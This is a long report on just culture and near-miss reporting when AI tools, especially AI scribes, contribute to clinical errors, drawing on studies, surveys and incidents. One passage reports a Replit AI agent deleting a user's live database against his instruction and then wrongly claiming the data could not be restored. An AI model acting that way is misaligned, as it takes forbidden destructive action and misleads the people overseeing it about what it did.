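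Reason's questions are easier to answer for Vaught's override of the drug cabinet than for the warnings she missed. She said that nurses at the hospital overrode the cabinet every day because a recent change of computer systems had made it hard to get drugs otherwise. If that is right, the override passes the substitution test. Other nurses might have misread one label in a hurry, but prosecutors argued that nobody exercising care would have missed so many warnings. In Marx's terms, overriding was at-risk behavior and picking the wrong drug was an error, unless she had noticed the danger and continued anyway.

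The jury considered nearly the same question. Under Tennessee law, a reckless person consciously disregards a serious risk, while a criminally negligent person fails to perceive the risk, in a gross departure from ordinary care. The jury rejected the charge of reckless homicide and convicted her of criminally negligent homicide, so on that count she was not reckless by Marx's definition. The court punished her for failing to see a danger, which his doctrine treats as a reason to console or coach.

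Vanderbilt had not been lenient with Vaught either, but even a perfect just-culture policy there would have given her no defense in court. European pilots can also be prosecuted for errors, because Regulation 376/2014 does not override national criminal law. Marx said in a 2007 interview that he worried about this, and that one big event could derail the just-culture movement once the press and prosecutors wanted someone to blame.

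Townley, Pogue and McHugh (2022), cited in ECRI's *Is Your Organization Still Punishing Human Error?*, called prosecuting clinicians for errors a setback for safe hospital workplaces. Kentucky responded to the verdict in 2024 with a law that shields health workers from criminal liability for errors, except in cases of gross negligence or intentional misconduct. It is harder to establish how many nurses have kept quiet because of the case, since reports that were never written can't be counted.

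### How punitive workplaces are

Prosecutions for honest mistakes are rare, and most people who hesitate to report are worried about their manager. ECRI's *The quiet power of accountability* (2025), written with the Just Culture Company, tries to measure how much they have to fear. It analyzes two decades of data from a patient-safety survey that the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) offers to hospitals. It also draws on thousands of data points, gathered over two years, on how punitively 12 industries respond to their workers' errors.

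ECRI's *Analysis of punitive workplace cultures across industries signals improvements are still needed*, the announcement of a study, reports that police, aviation and emergency medical services were the most punitive toward human error, and education, research laboratories and healthcare the least. Even so, only 60% of healthcare workers believed that their organization responds to error without punishment. Organizations committed to just culture could improve their rate of punitive responses by as much as 35% in one year, according to the announcement.

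These figures deserve some caution because the announcement does not give the number of respondents in each industry or explain how they were found, so readers cannot tell from it whether the gap between aviation and healthcare is large or small. "As high as 35%" describes the best result, and a typical one could be much lower. The Just Culture Company, which ECRI bought in 2024, sells the training that the article recommends.

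The 60% is also hard to compare with earlier years. AHRQ's *Using Just Culture To Improve Hospital SOPS Results* gives 45% for the same topic in 2016, when it scored lowest in the survey. AHRQ has since revised the questionnaire, including the questions on this topic, so part of the rise may come from the new wording.

Aviation's place near the top is surprising because hospitals and railways modeled confidential reporting systems on aviation's. ECRI's chief executive, Schabacker, writes that aviation has largely accepted human error and designs its systems to withstand it, but his own organization's data suggest that it also punishes the people who make errors. An airline can fit a cockpit with warnings that catch a pilot's slip and still discipline the pilot. Marx's history of the subject also fits. He says aviation concentrated on building a safe haven for people who report errors and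 was late to consider how managers should treat people day to day.

If the ranking is correct, the people who send NASA so many reports work in one of the more punitive industries. That makes it less likely that a workplace must be forgiving before people will report. It may be enough to protect the reports, by keeping names from people who could punish or by signing an agreement that binds them.

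### Two nights with an AI recommendation

An invented case shows how the tests work when the advice comes from a machine. A hospital uses software that looks for bleeding on brain scans. At night the emergency doctor decides whether a patient goes home, and a radiologist reads every scan the next morning.

On Monday night, the software reports no bleeding on a man's scan. With 20 people waiting, the doctor accepts the result without opening the images and sends him home. The radiologist finds a small bleed, the hospital calls the man back, and he comes to no harm. On Tuesday night, the software flags a bleed on a woman's scan. The doctor, who no longer trusts it, opens the images, mistakes the bleed for a harmless calcium deposit, and overrides the software. The radiologist happens to look at the scan early and stops the discharge.

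The doctor intended no harm, was sober, and fell far short of the European threshold of manifest disregard for an obvious risk. Neither decision would be punished under any of the main versions of the doctrine, though Bevan Brittan's reading would allow a manager to consider discipline for Monday's. Tuesday's mistake was a human error, since the doctor looked at the images and honestly misread them. Monday's was probably at-risk behavior, and Marx would coach the doctor and ask why skipping the images was so tempting. If the doctor had approved the whole night's results in advance without reading any of them, knowing that the software missed bleeds, nearly everyone would call it reckless.

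Marx's rule that managers should judge a choice regardless of its outcome makes their job harder. If a doctor missed a patient's bleed by relying on the software without opening the images, the doctor probably made the same choice for several other patients whose scans the software read correctly. A manager who coaches the doctor only about the missed bleed is judging the outcome. To follow Marx's rule, the manager has to ask about every unopened scan in the department.

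The substitution test needs a known standard of good practice, and there often isn't one for how carefully to check AI output. If doctors have to read each scan as though the software did not exist, the hospital gains little speed from it, but if they may rely on it entirely, they are no safeguard against its errors. Colleagues asked to apply the test would probably say that they might have made the same mistake. In simulations that Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health describes in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), 75% of physicians missed an error in a draft message that AI had written for them. Under the substitution test, the doctor is blameless, and so is nearly everyone else who misses such an error. That is fair to the individual, but a hospital that did nothing more would leave the next patient at the same risk.

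The same test is hard to apply to Tuesday's mistake for a different reason. A colleague who had not lived through Monday might have trusted the flag, so the result depends on whether the previous night counts as part of the situation. Reason's chart has no rule for that. Under his last question, about earlier unsafe acts, Monday's mistake could even count against the doctor, although Tuesday's was partly a reaction to it.

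Reason's third question allows for rules that nobody could follow. A policy that every doctor must open every image may be unworkable with 20 patients waiting. But the manager who answers the question may also have drawn up the rota, and may have cut the number of doctors because the software was meant to save time. Dekker's objection applies strongly here, because the person deciding what counts as acceptable conduct has an interest in the answer. A panel that includes emergency doctors from another department would be a better judge.

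Whether a doctor should have foreseen a software error depends partly on what the vendor disclosed. The foresight test concerns risks that an average colleague would recognize, and if the vendor knew that the software often misses small bleeds but told nobody, a doctor could not have recognized that weakness. The doctor had somewhat more reason to foresee the risk if a warning was in a training module completed six months earlier, but hardly more if it was on page 40 of a manual. An update may also have changed the software's behavior since the training. Reason wrote his questions for judging a person, so a manager can work through them without contacting the vendor.

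A doctor who opened the images, glanced at them, and saw no bleed because the software had reported none would have shown automation bias, which is closer to a human error than to a choice. To a manager reading the record, this might look the same as deciding not to bother checking. Only the doctor knows which it was, and will say so only if it is safe to.

Software logs may change that. If the system records whether a doctor opened the images and for how long, a manager can reconstruct Monday night without a report. The European protection for aviation staff applies to breaches that come to light only because someone reported them, and to penalties based on what the reporter supplied. A log would give an employer separate grounds for a penalty. A hospital that wants candid reports about its AI tools therefore has to extend its promise to the logs, or staff will assume that the logs have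 already revealed their errors to managers.

### Blame for following or rejecting the machine

If the patients in this example had come to harm, the doctor might have faced a jury as well as a manager. Researchers have tested how ordinary people assign blame in such cases, and their subjects harshly judged a doctor who rejected advice that turned out to be right.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a scenario in which an AI system recommended a treatment and the patient was harmed. They varied whether the AI recommended standard or unusual care, and whether the physician followed the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, physicians who accepted the advice were blamed less than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting it in favor of the standard treatment did not similarly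 reduce blame.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025), more than 1,300 people acted as mock jurors in a suit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When the AI had also missed the brain bleed, 50% sided with the patient, compared with 73% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. For the lung cancer, the figures were 64% and 79%.

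These jurors would probably judge Tuesday's decision more harshly, because the software had found the bleed and the doctor dismissed it. Yet Tuesday's decision is more defensible under the just-culture tests, because the doctor looked at the images and used judgment. A doctor who knows how juries think has a reason to go along with the software, and an even stronger reason to keep quiet about an override that went wrong. The studies are limited because their participants read short descriptions and did not hear witnesses or deliberate. Both studies tested cases in which the patient was hurt, so they offer little guidance on near misses.

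Bernstein and colleagues also told some participants how often the AI raised false alarms, and this tended to reduce the blame on a radiologist who had disagreed with it. Vendors' disclosures matter here again, because without published error rates a doctor would struggle to explain why a flag that turned out to be right had not seemed conclusive.

The contract between a hospital and its supplier often determines who is responsible for an error. Ratwani says that makers of electronic health records typically include a hold-harmless clause that makes the customer responsible for what goes wrong. He sees the same pattern forming with AI, as US states pass rules that put the burden on healthcare providers. He wants a shared model in which companies are responsible for their part in a safety problem, and he warns that hospitals will otherwise hesitate to adopt the tools.

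Such clauses also affect what just culture can achieve inside the hospital. The doctor may face coaching and the hospital a lawsuit, while the company whose software missed the bleed may face neither. The company then has less reason to publish its error rates or ask its customers to report near misses. The hospital can partly correct this by requiring the supplier, at purchase, to disclose known weaknesses, announce updates and respond to reports.

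### Workers who hide their AI use

All of this assumes that the manager knows an AI system was involved, but workers often hide it. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie et al., 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of the employees surveyed, 57% said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its output as their own work, and 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. Microsoft and LinkedIn's *2024 Work Trend Index* found that 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. These surveys cover office workers of all kinds rather than clinicians specifically, and Microsoft sells AI tools. Both also rely on people admitting to these things, so the true figures could well be higher.

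Some of the reluctance to report AI near misses is reasonable. *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) describes four experiments in which people expected others to think them lazier and less competent if they used AI, and evaluators did judge AI users that way. A lawyer who reports that a chatbot invented a case in her draft therefore admits two embarrassing things, the near miss and her use of the chatbot.

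A ban makes this worse because the tests treat knowingly breaking a rule differently from making an error. Suppose a hospital forbids public chatbots, and a nurse uses one to convert a dose. She notices that the answer is ten times too high and does the calculation by hand. Her mistake, if she made one, was an honest error that she caught. But to explain it she has to admit that she knowingly broke a rule, which moves her from the error branch of Reason's chart to the violation branch. Aviation's waiver would not help her either, because it covers only inadvertent violations. Her safest course is to say nothing, so the hospital doesn't learn that the chatbot gets doses wrong or that its nurses are using one.

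The reports that a ban suppresses are probably the ones a hospital needs most, because staff turn to unapproved tools where the approved ones are slow or missing, and nobody has tested the unapproved ones for the job. According to Marx, when managers do not enforce a ban, staff tend to break it routinely but are still too afraid to report.

A hospital may still have good reasons for the ban, above all to keep patients' records out of public software. It can keep the rule but promise not to use near-miss reports to enforce it, much as the FAA may not use a pilot's report to NASA as evidence. The promise will sometimes protect a person who has been careless with records. An employer could limit this protection by excluding deliberate disclosure of patient data, or by covering each person only once. It could also offer an approved tool that does the same job, so that staff have less to hide.

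Candor about AI also depends on candor in general. The American Association of Critical-Care Nurses' *Silence in Healthcare Still Kills* (2026), a survey of more than 3,500 clinicians and administrators, found that 53% of those who saw colleagues make mistakes confronted the person and said everything they thought. In the most candid tenth of teams, 89% looked for ways to improve care, compared with 32% of the less candid teams, and the candid teams were also more likely to take up new technology. The survey can't establish that candor caused these differences, since good managers might produce both. But a team that already tells a colleague about a wrong dose would find it easier to mention a wrong answer from a chatbot.

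## What near misses look like when AI gives the recommendation

A promise not to punish helps only people who know they have something to report. A pilot who strays into controlled airspace usually finds out, if only from a controller, but a doctor who signs an AI-drafted note with a line missing may never notice. Whether an AI error gets reported therefore depends on what went wrong and what prevented harm.

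| What went wrong | What prevented the harm | Does the user know? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI gave a wrong output and the user rejected it | The user's check | Yes |
| The AI gave a wrong output and the user accepted it | Luck, or someone further down the line | Rarely |
| The AI gave a correct output and the user overrode it | Luck, or a later check | Only if the truth comes out |
| The AI left something out | Luck, or someone who remembers what was said | Almost never |
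| An update changed how the AI behaves | Someone who noticed that familiar results looked different | Sometimes |
| An AI agent went beyond its instructions | Someone who stopped it or undid its work | Usually, if the action was conspicuous |

One event can belong in two rows, since an update may be what causes an omission.

### A case of each

Cardiologists at OLVG, a hospital in Amsterdam, once found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft note. The patient had described their cancer history during the visit, and the AI scribe had turned it into advice that no cardiologist would give. The cardiologists also write in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* that they used to sign junior doctors' notes after a quick scan, but came to think this was unsafe with AI drafts. A wrong output that the user catches is the easiest near miss to report, because the user knows what the software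 produced, what was wrong with it and what happened next.

A healthy London man in his twenties received a letter inviting him to an eye screening for people with diabetes, which he did not have. The invitation apparently resulted from a summary in his medical record by Annie, Anima Health's AI tool for summarizing documents sent to family doctors. He had gone to the hospital with tonsillitis, but Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reports that the summary listed chest pain, probable angina, type 2 diabetes and drugs with doses, and placed the hospital in "Health City". An employee at the practice had spotted the mistake and started a corrected version, then got distracted and saved the original. The day after the man opened the letter, he happened to have a routine blood test, and the nurse questioned the diagnosis. The employee presumably believed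 the correction was on file and so saw nothing to report.

In aviation, crews have overridden correct instructions from a collision-avoidance system, though that system is rule-based and not AI in today's sense. In January 2001, a trainee controller in Japan confused two Japan Airlines flights and told the wrong one to descend. That plane's system told the crew to climb, but the captain followed the controller. The other jet was descending on its own system's instruction, and the two narrowly missed each other. The captain's last-second dive injured about 100 people, so the incident was a near miss only as a collision. In July 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, another crew obeyed a controller against the system's instruction, and the resulting collision killed 71 people. Investigators could establish this because recorders had kept both the systems' instructions and the crews' actions. A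 doctor who dismisses a correct AI warning about a brain bleed may learn of the mistake only if the patient returns or a colleague looks at the scan again.

Omissions can be as small as one word. Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, collected a case in which an AI scribe dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination". The patient was led to believe they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage, when the test had found none. In another case, the summary left out a consultant's instruction to request a repeat prescription for migraine medication. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes both cases and notes that patients are often the ones who notice. A patient quoted in Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* (2026) said that information they had typed into an Anima system that sorts appointment requests had several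 times not reached the doctor, who had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

An update can change how a tool behaves while its name stays the same. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on the same programming problems. The share of answers that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the later version wrapped its code in extra formatting. Both versions are long out of date, but updates can still cause this kind of problem. A program that ran the code without removing the formatting would have failed at once, and its owner would have looked for the reason. If an AI scribe began to shorten medication lists after an update, no program would fail, and the change could go unnoticed.

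An AI agent, software that carries out tasks itself instead of only advising, can also do something its user has forbidden. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted his live database after he had told it to make no further changes. According to the agent's messages, the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it with an ordinary rollback. Replit's chief executive apologized and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. Nobody stopped the agent in time, so the harm was limited only because the deletion was reversible. A missing database is hard to overlook, but a user would have much less chance of noticing that an agent had opened a file without permission.

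### Why accepted errors and omissions rarely produce a report

People report only the events they notice. A doctor who signs a wrong AI draft because it looked fine has the same experience as one who signs a correct draft, and so doesn't know there is anything to report. Immunity and confidentiality won't change this, because the doctor isn't staying silent out of fear of punishment.

An omission is harder to catch than an accepted error, which stays on the page, where a nurse or the patient may come across it later. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* that a doctor can catch an invented symptom by recognizing that something on the screen is wrong, but has to recall the conversation to catch a missing one. Recalling it is harder after several more patients.

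Software that checks the notes has a similar weakness. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested eight ways of having a second language model compare a note with the transcript. They gave each checker a flawed and a clean version of the same note and counted how often it scored the flawed one lower. Results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered detail, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission, where chance is 0.50. Rewording the instructions did not help. Detection improved when the software first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A hospital could run such a check before the doctor signs, though the benchmark's thresholds did not carry over to notes from commercial scribes.

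### How often people miss an error in front of them

Ratwani's figure that 75% of physicians missed an error in an AI-drafted message appears to come from *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), a study that Biro also led. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes it. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington each worked through 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed them before "sending".

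For each of the four erroneous drafts, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error. On average, physicians missed 66.6% of these drafts, and only one physician fixed all four. The 75% that Ratwani gave at a public event is probably a rounded version of this published average or comes from a different breakdown.

The study was small and used invented messages from patients the physicians had never met. Doctors might do better with patients they know, or worse with 60 messages waiting. The researchers also judged by edits alone, so they counted an error as missed even if the physician noticed it but thought it too minor to fix. Afterwards, 90% of the participants called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use. If asked for near misses at the end of the session, most of these physicians would have had few or none to report.

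Experience protects people somewhat from following wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so even they were wrong more than half the time. The suggestions were simulated, and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate, so the figures show how people respond to advice they trust but do not predict how often radiologists make mistakes in practice.

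Other results are more encouraging. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians wrote discharge notes from AI drafts, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five removed these false details, but the least experienced physician left them in. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and other healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

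These findings are compatible. A doctor who has just treated a patient knows whether there was a splint, but a doctor answering a stranger's message has to check each statement against a chart. People catch AI errors when they already know the right answer, so the near misses they report will come mostly from work they could have done well without the AI, and few from work where they most needed its help.

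### Errors per consultation in AI-drafted notes

Researchers have counted the everyday errors of AI scribes more closely than those of any other AI tool. Biro and colleagues had medical residents read out scripts based on 11 real visits while two commercial scribes listened. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (2025), Anderson, Mohan and colleagues played recordings of 14 simulated visits to five scribes and compared the notes with a checklist of what each should contain. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), Taylor, Jost and colleagues asked physicians at the University of California, Davis, to rate notes from their own visits during a 2024 pilot. The 2026 audit by Fox and colleagues, which found the nifedipine error, used AI models to identify possible errors and then try to refute them.

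| Evaluation | Notes examined | Errors found | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 44, from two scribes | 2.9 per note; 31 notes had at least one | 83% of one scribe's errors, 54% of the other's |
| Anderson and colleagues | 14 visits, each through five scribes | 16.4 per visit, 3.0 of them potentially causing moderate to severe harm | 76.3% of errors |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356, from one scribe | 5.3% of notes had an error that posed a serious risk if left uncorrected | In 18% of notes |
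| Fox and colleagues | 565, from three scribes | 1.1 per note; 31.3% of notes had at least one | 23.1% of errors; in 15.4% of notes |

The gap between 1.1 and 16.4 errors reflects differences in counting more than differences between the scribes. Anderson and colleagues counted every checklist item that a note missed or got wrong. Their average also includes a free product that got 46.1% of the items wrong, compared with 16.7% to 23.3% for the four commercial ones. The exact figure of 16.4 is doubtful because it falls outside the confidence interval they report for it, 9.0 to 11.0.

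Fox and colleagues measured the effect of the counting rules. They had the same model review the same suspected errors from a fifth of their notes twice, changing only the instructions. The reviewer confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a confirmed failure. A vendor's claim that its scribe errs in 5% of notes therefore means little until the vendor explains what it counted. A hospital can still track one product over time if it keeps counting the same way.

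Not all omissions matter, either. The emergency department researchers found six omissions in the AI drafts, then checked the notes that six physicians had written by hand for the same cases. In 21 of those 36 notes, the physician had left out the same item. Human notes also contain invented details. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's own comparison that flagged hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. Vendors have an interest in such comparisons, but a fair test of an AI scribe needs a human baseline.

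The errors that remain can be serious. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, one scribe halved a paracetamol dose, and another replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with the antihistamine cetirizine. Two of the three products recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations, including one in which the clinician had said aloud that an examination was impossible. In Anderson and colleagues' simulated case of pneumonia with sepsis, the doctor ordered immediate admission and an intravenous antibiotic. The free product recorded that the doctor was only considering admission and would wait for confirmation of an infection before starting antibiotics. The reviewers gave that error their highest rating, a risk of death.

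Doctors who use AI scribes daily tend to take a milder view. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British family doctors, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of their AI documentation. Among users, 52% considered the errors insignificant or minor, though they could only judge the errors they had caught.

### How an AI error goes down as something else

Attribution means recognizing that an AI system contributed to an event and recording which system it was. It can fail even when someone notices and reports the error. Healthcare Innovation quotes Ratwani as saying at a public event that frontline staff may meet a safety problem and connect it with "something completely different" from the AI. MedStar's reporting system lets staff indicate that AI may have played a part, but he called this a weak solution for that reason.

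The London diabetes case shows one way this happens. A National Health Service representative described it as a "one-off case of human error" because an employee had saved the wrong version. That was true, but the software had also produced the fictitious patient history that the employee had to correct. If an incident database records only the human error, the practice will remind staff to save the right file, and no one will be prompted to ask how many other summaries mention Health City. Another health service employee told Nolan that such human errors are "fairly inevitable" when the AI's summaries are completely inaccurate.

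The last person to touch a document is the easiest to name as the cause of an error, and the earlier steps are often hidden. An AI scribe converts speech to text, and a language model then writes the note from it. Anderson and colleagues found an average of 13.9 errors in each transcript, about a fifth of which reached the note, and they thought many of the medication errors began in the transcript. A doctor reading the finished note cannot tell whether an error came from the microphone, the transcription or the summary. An interpreter is another possible source of error. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* found that scribes carried interpreters' mistakes into the notes of simulated English and Spanish visits. A reviewer who compared such a note with the patient's account might blame the scribe for the interpreter's mistake.

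Some patients and frontline staff do not know that AI was involved, according to Nicoleta Economou, who directs AI governance at Duke Health. The London man found the cause only because the entry in his record carried the words "generated by Annie AI". His case supports the recommendation in ECRI's *Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma* to document when AI informs a diagnosis. A label in the record lets a nurse or patient attribute to AI an error that the original user never saw, while a question on a reporting form helps only people who already suspect the AI.

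### What a usable report contains

A report that reads "the AI got the drug wrong" gives an investigator almost nothing to work with. To reconstruct the event, someone needs to know four things:

- **The system and its version**, including the note template or other settings in use, and the date and time.
- **The input**, meaning everything the system had to work with, such as the audio, the typed question and any part of the patient's chart it could read.
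- **The output as the user saw it**, before any edits.
- **What the user did and why**, including what made the output look right or wrong.

The Amsterdam cardiologists' scribe once turned the heart drug nebivolol into a Dutch phrase meaning that the patient reported no fun. After the doctor corrects such an error, the signed note contains the right drug and no trace of the problem. If the draft survives, an investigator can see that the error came from the sound of the word. The recording would confirm it, but the hospital's system deletes recordings a week after it produces the note, so the best evidence is gone if the doctor files a report in the second week.

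Version numbers can be just as hard to get. Fox and colleagues had none for their three scribes. They collected most of their notes in August 2026 and the rest in June, so they could date their results but not tell whether the software had changed in between. A user with a complaint is in the same position, and only the vendor can confirm whether the software changed.

Running the same input again may produce a different output, so an investigator can't count on a rerun to fill the gaps in a thin report. A language model builds its text piece by piece. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces, and the software usually picks among them with some randomness, so one different word early on can change the rest of the note. The vendor can turn the randomness down, but small variations in how busy servers do the arithmetic can still change which piece is picked when two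 are almost equally likely. Anderson and colleagues cite an earlier test of their own in which they gave ChatGPT the same transcripts three times, and only 53% of the clinical details were correct across all three runs.

The input may also have changed without anyone noticing. When patients in the audited recordings said "yesterday", some scribes calculated the date from the day Fox and colleagues ran the recording, so running the same audio a month later would give a different date. A scribe that reads the patient's chart will also get different input once someone has corrected the chart.

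A clean second run is weak evidence that the first report was mistaken. Suppose an AI scribe leaves out a patient's allergy in one run out of 20. A single rerun will look fine 95% of the time, so an investigator who closes the case if one rerun is clean will usually miss a real fault. Even ten reruns will all look fine about 60% of the time (0.95^10).

Users can't be expected to supply all this by hand, but the software could attach the version, the input and the original draft at the press of a button. The user would then only have to write a sentence about what was wrong and how they noticed. Physicians in Taylor and colleagues' pilot took a median of 38 seconds to rate a note, compared with the half hour NASA estimates for an aviation report. Most still rated fewer than the 20 notes requested, despite repeated reminders. Automatic attachment also puts a patient's conversation into the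 report, so whoever receives it has to de-identify the patient as well as the reporter.

### What logs add to human reports

Software can also record what users do with its output, whether or not they report anything. Taylor and colleagues obtained such a record from their scribe's vendor, which compared each draft with the signed note. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. Because of technical problems, the vendor could supply the record for only 960 of the 7,545 notes.

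Voluntary feedback captures much less than even this partial record. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines a scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, whose app let physicians comment on each note. Physicians did so for 467 of 50,123 visits, or 0.93%. Only 55 of the 470 physicians commented, and one wrote 151 of the comments. A cluster of complaints about sleep medicine seems to have come from a single specialist, so it does not show that the scribe was especially bad in that specialty. The two hospital systems used different measures, but if physicians in San Francisco edited notes anywhere near as often as those in Davis, they left nearly all of their corrections unexplained.

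Physicians gave reasons in their comments, writing that the scribe had misspelled a drug, confused a patient's history with a caregiver's, or left out how to taper a medication. In each case, an edit log would show only that some words had changed.

The amount of text clinicians change in an AI draft is a poor measure of its errors. According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, clinicians often turn paragraphs into lists, move a surgical history to its proper heading or cut repetition, and only some of their edits may reflect inaccuracies. In the Davis figures, ear, nose and throat specialists rewrote a median of 34.4% of each draft, about four times as much as family doctors, yet gave a perfect safety score to all 26 notes they rated. There were only three of these specialists, but their heavy editing evidently reflected how they like a note to read.

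Overrides are as ambiguous as edits. RaDonda Vaught said nurses at her hospital overrode the drug cabinet every day. If so, a count of overrides would have included her fatal one among many that were harmless and perhaps necessary. A log of dismissed warnings on brain scans would include both false alarms that doctors rightly ignored and warnings about bleeding patients whom they sent home. To tell them apart, the hospital has to find out what each scan showed.

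Logs are even less useful for finding errors that users accept. An unedited note may be perfect, or the doctor may not have read it. If physicians start editing less over several months, the scribe may have improved or they may have stopped checking, and these explanations call for opposite responses. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the shares of heavily edited and unedited notes for signs of declining vigilance.

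Logs are most useful for deciding where to ask questions. If dismissed warnings double in the week after an update, a hospital can call a few of the doctors involved and ask what they saw, much as NASA's analysts telephone pilots. It can also compare a sample of overrides with the final diagnoses. Neither reports nor logs will show omissions or errors that users accepted, so someone has to check a sample of signed notes against the recordings, and at a hospital like OLVG they have a week to do it.

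## How many near misses are reported and whether reports prevent harm

An AI error leads to a report only if somebody notices it, recognizes that the AI caused it and takes the trouble to file. The number of reports a safety office can expect is therefore a product:

reports = events × share noticed × share attributed to the tool × share filed

Suppose an AI tool gives staff at a hypothetical hospital 10,000 recommendations in a month, and 2% of them (200) are wrong. Staff notice a quarter of the errors (50), trace half of those to the tool (25), and report a fifth of those to the safety office (5). The reporting rate, the share of events that someone reports, is 5 out of 200, or 2.5%. The table changes one quantity at a time.

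| What changes | Errors | Noticed | Attributed to the tool | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| The tool makes twice as many errors | 400 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Staff become twice as willing to file | 200 | 50 | 25 | 10 |
| Staff notice half as many errors | 200 | 25 | 12.5 | 2.5 |

The safety office sees only the last column. A rise from 5 to 10 reports could mean that the tool has become dangerous or that staff have begun to trust the office. If staff grow used to the tool and stop checking it, 175 errors could pass unnoticed instead of 150, while reports fall to 2.5 and safety appears to improve.

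A promise of protection mainly affects the last step, the decision to report. Even if staff in the example reported every error they noticed and traced to the tool, the office would receive only 25 reports.

Aviation's counts have the same problem. A New York Times investigation, quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Airline Close Calls*, found that near misses in NASA's database had more than doubled in a decade, but could not tell whether safety had worsened or people were reporting more. *A House of Cards at 30,000 Feet*, a press release from the aviation data company AviatorDB, links a tripling of near-midair collisions in the same database, from 182 to 660 a year, to a shortage of controllers. The shortage may be real, but we cannot establish its effect from the count. Accidents can also raise the count. Kolomiiets (2026), in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus*, cites a study by Gao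 and colleagues, who found that accidents in US commercial aviation help predict how many voluntary reports follow.

### Harm that hospitals did not record

To measure a reporting rate, researchers have to find events without relying on reports. In hospitals, they do this by reading patients' records. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (OIG) had identified harm to Medicare patients who left the hospital in October 2018. It then asked the hospitals about 266 of those events, and 154 hospitals answered, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025).

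The hospitals had failed to capture 49% of the events in any incident-reporting or surveillance system, and the status of another 16% was unclear. They had definitely captured the other 94, or about 35%. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* gives reasons that have little to do with fear. In many cases staff did not regard the event as harm, or said that capturing it was not standard practice, often because the hospital defined harm narrowly.

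In 2012, the inspector general put the share of patient harm that hospitals missed at 86%, and TechTarget calls the new figure an improvement. The two figures may measure slightly different things, because the earlier study looked only for incident reports, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), while the newer one also counted other surveillance systems. Hospitals may have become better at finding harm without their staff becoming more willing to report it.

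Medicare or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured patient harm events to an outside body, and hospitals reported 5, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

All of this concerns patients who came to harm. Near misses are harder to measure because most of them, like the deleted nifedipine, leave nothing in the chart. *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* (As'ad, 2026) cites estimates that voluntary systems capture as few as 5% to 10% of patient-safety incidents, and adds that near misses are especially underrepresented. The share of near misses reported is therefore probably lower, but nobody seems to have a good figure for it.

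### What pilots leave out

Another method is to ask people what they experienced and what they reported. Haslbeck, Schmidt-Moll and Schubert (2015), in *Pilots’ Willingness to Report Aviation Incidents*, surveyed 86 pilots from one airline who were waiting for a simulator session. For each of 35 kinds of event, the pilots wrote down how many they had experienced in the past 12 months and how many they had reported. The unreported share is 1 − (events reported / events experienced).

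The pilots also graded each event by how well the crew had handled it. Many events in the mildest grade, where the crew had fully solved the problem, would not normally call for a report, so Haslbeck and colleagues calculated every share both with and without that grade.

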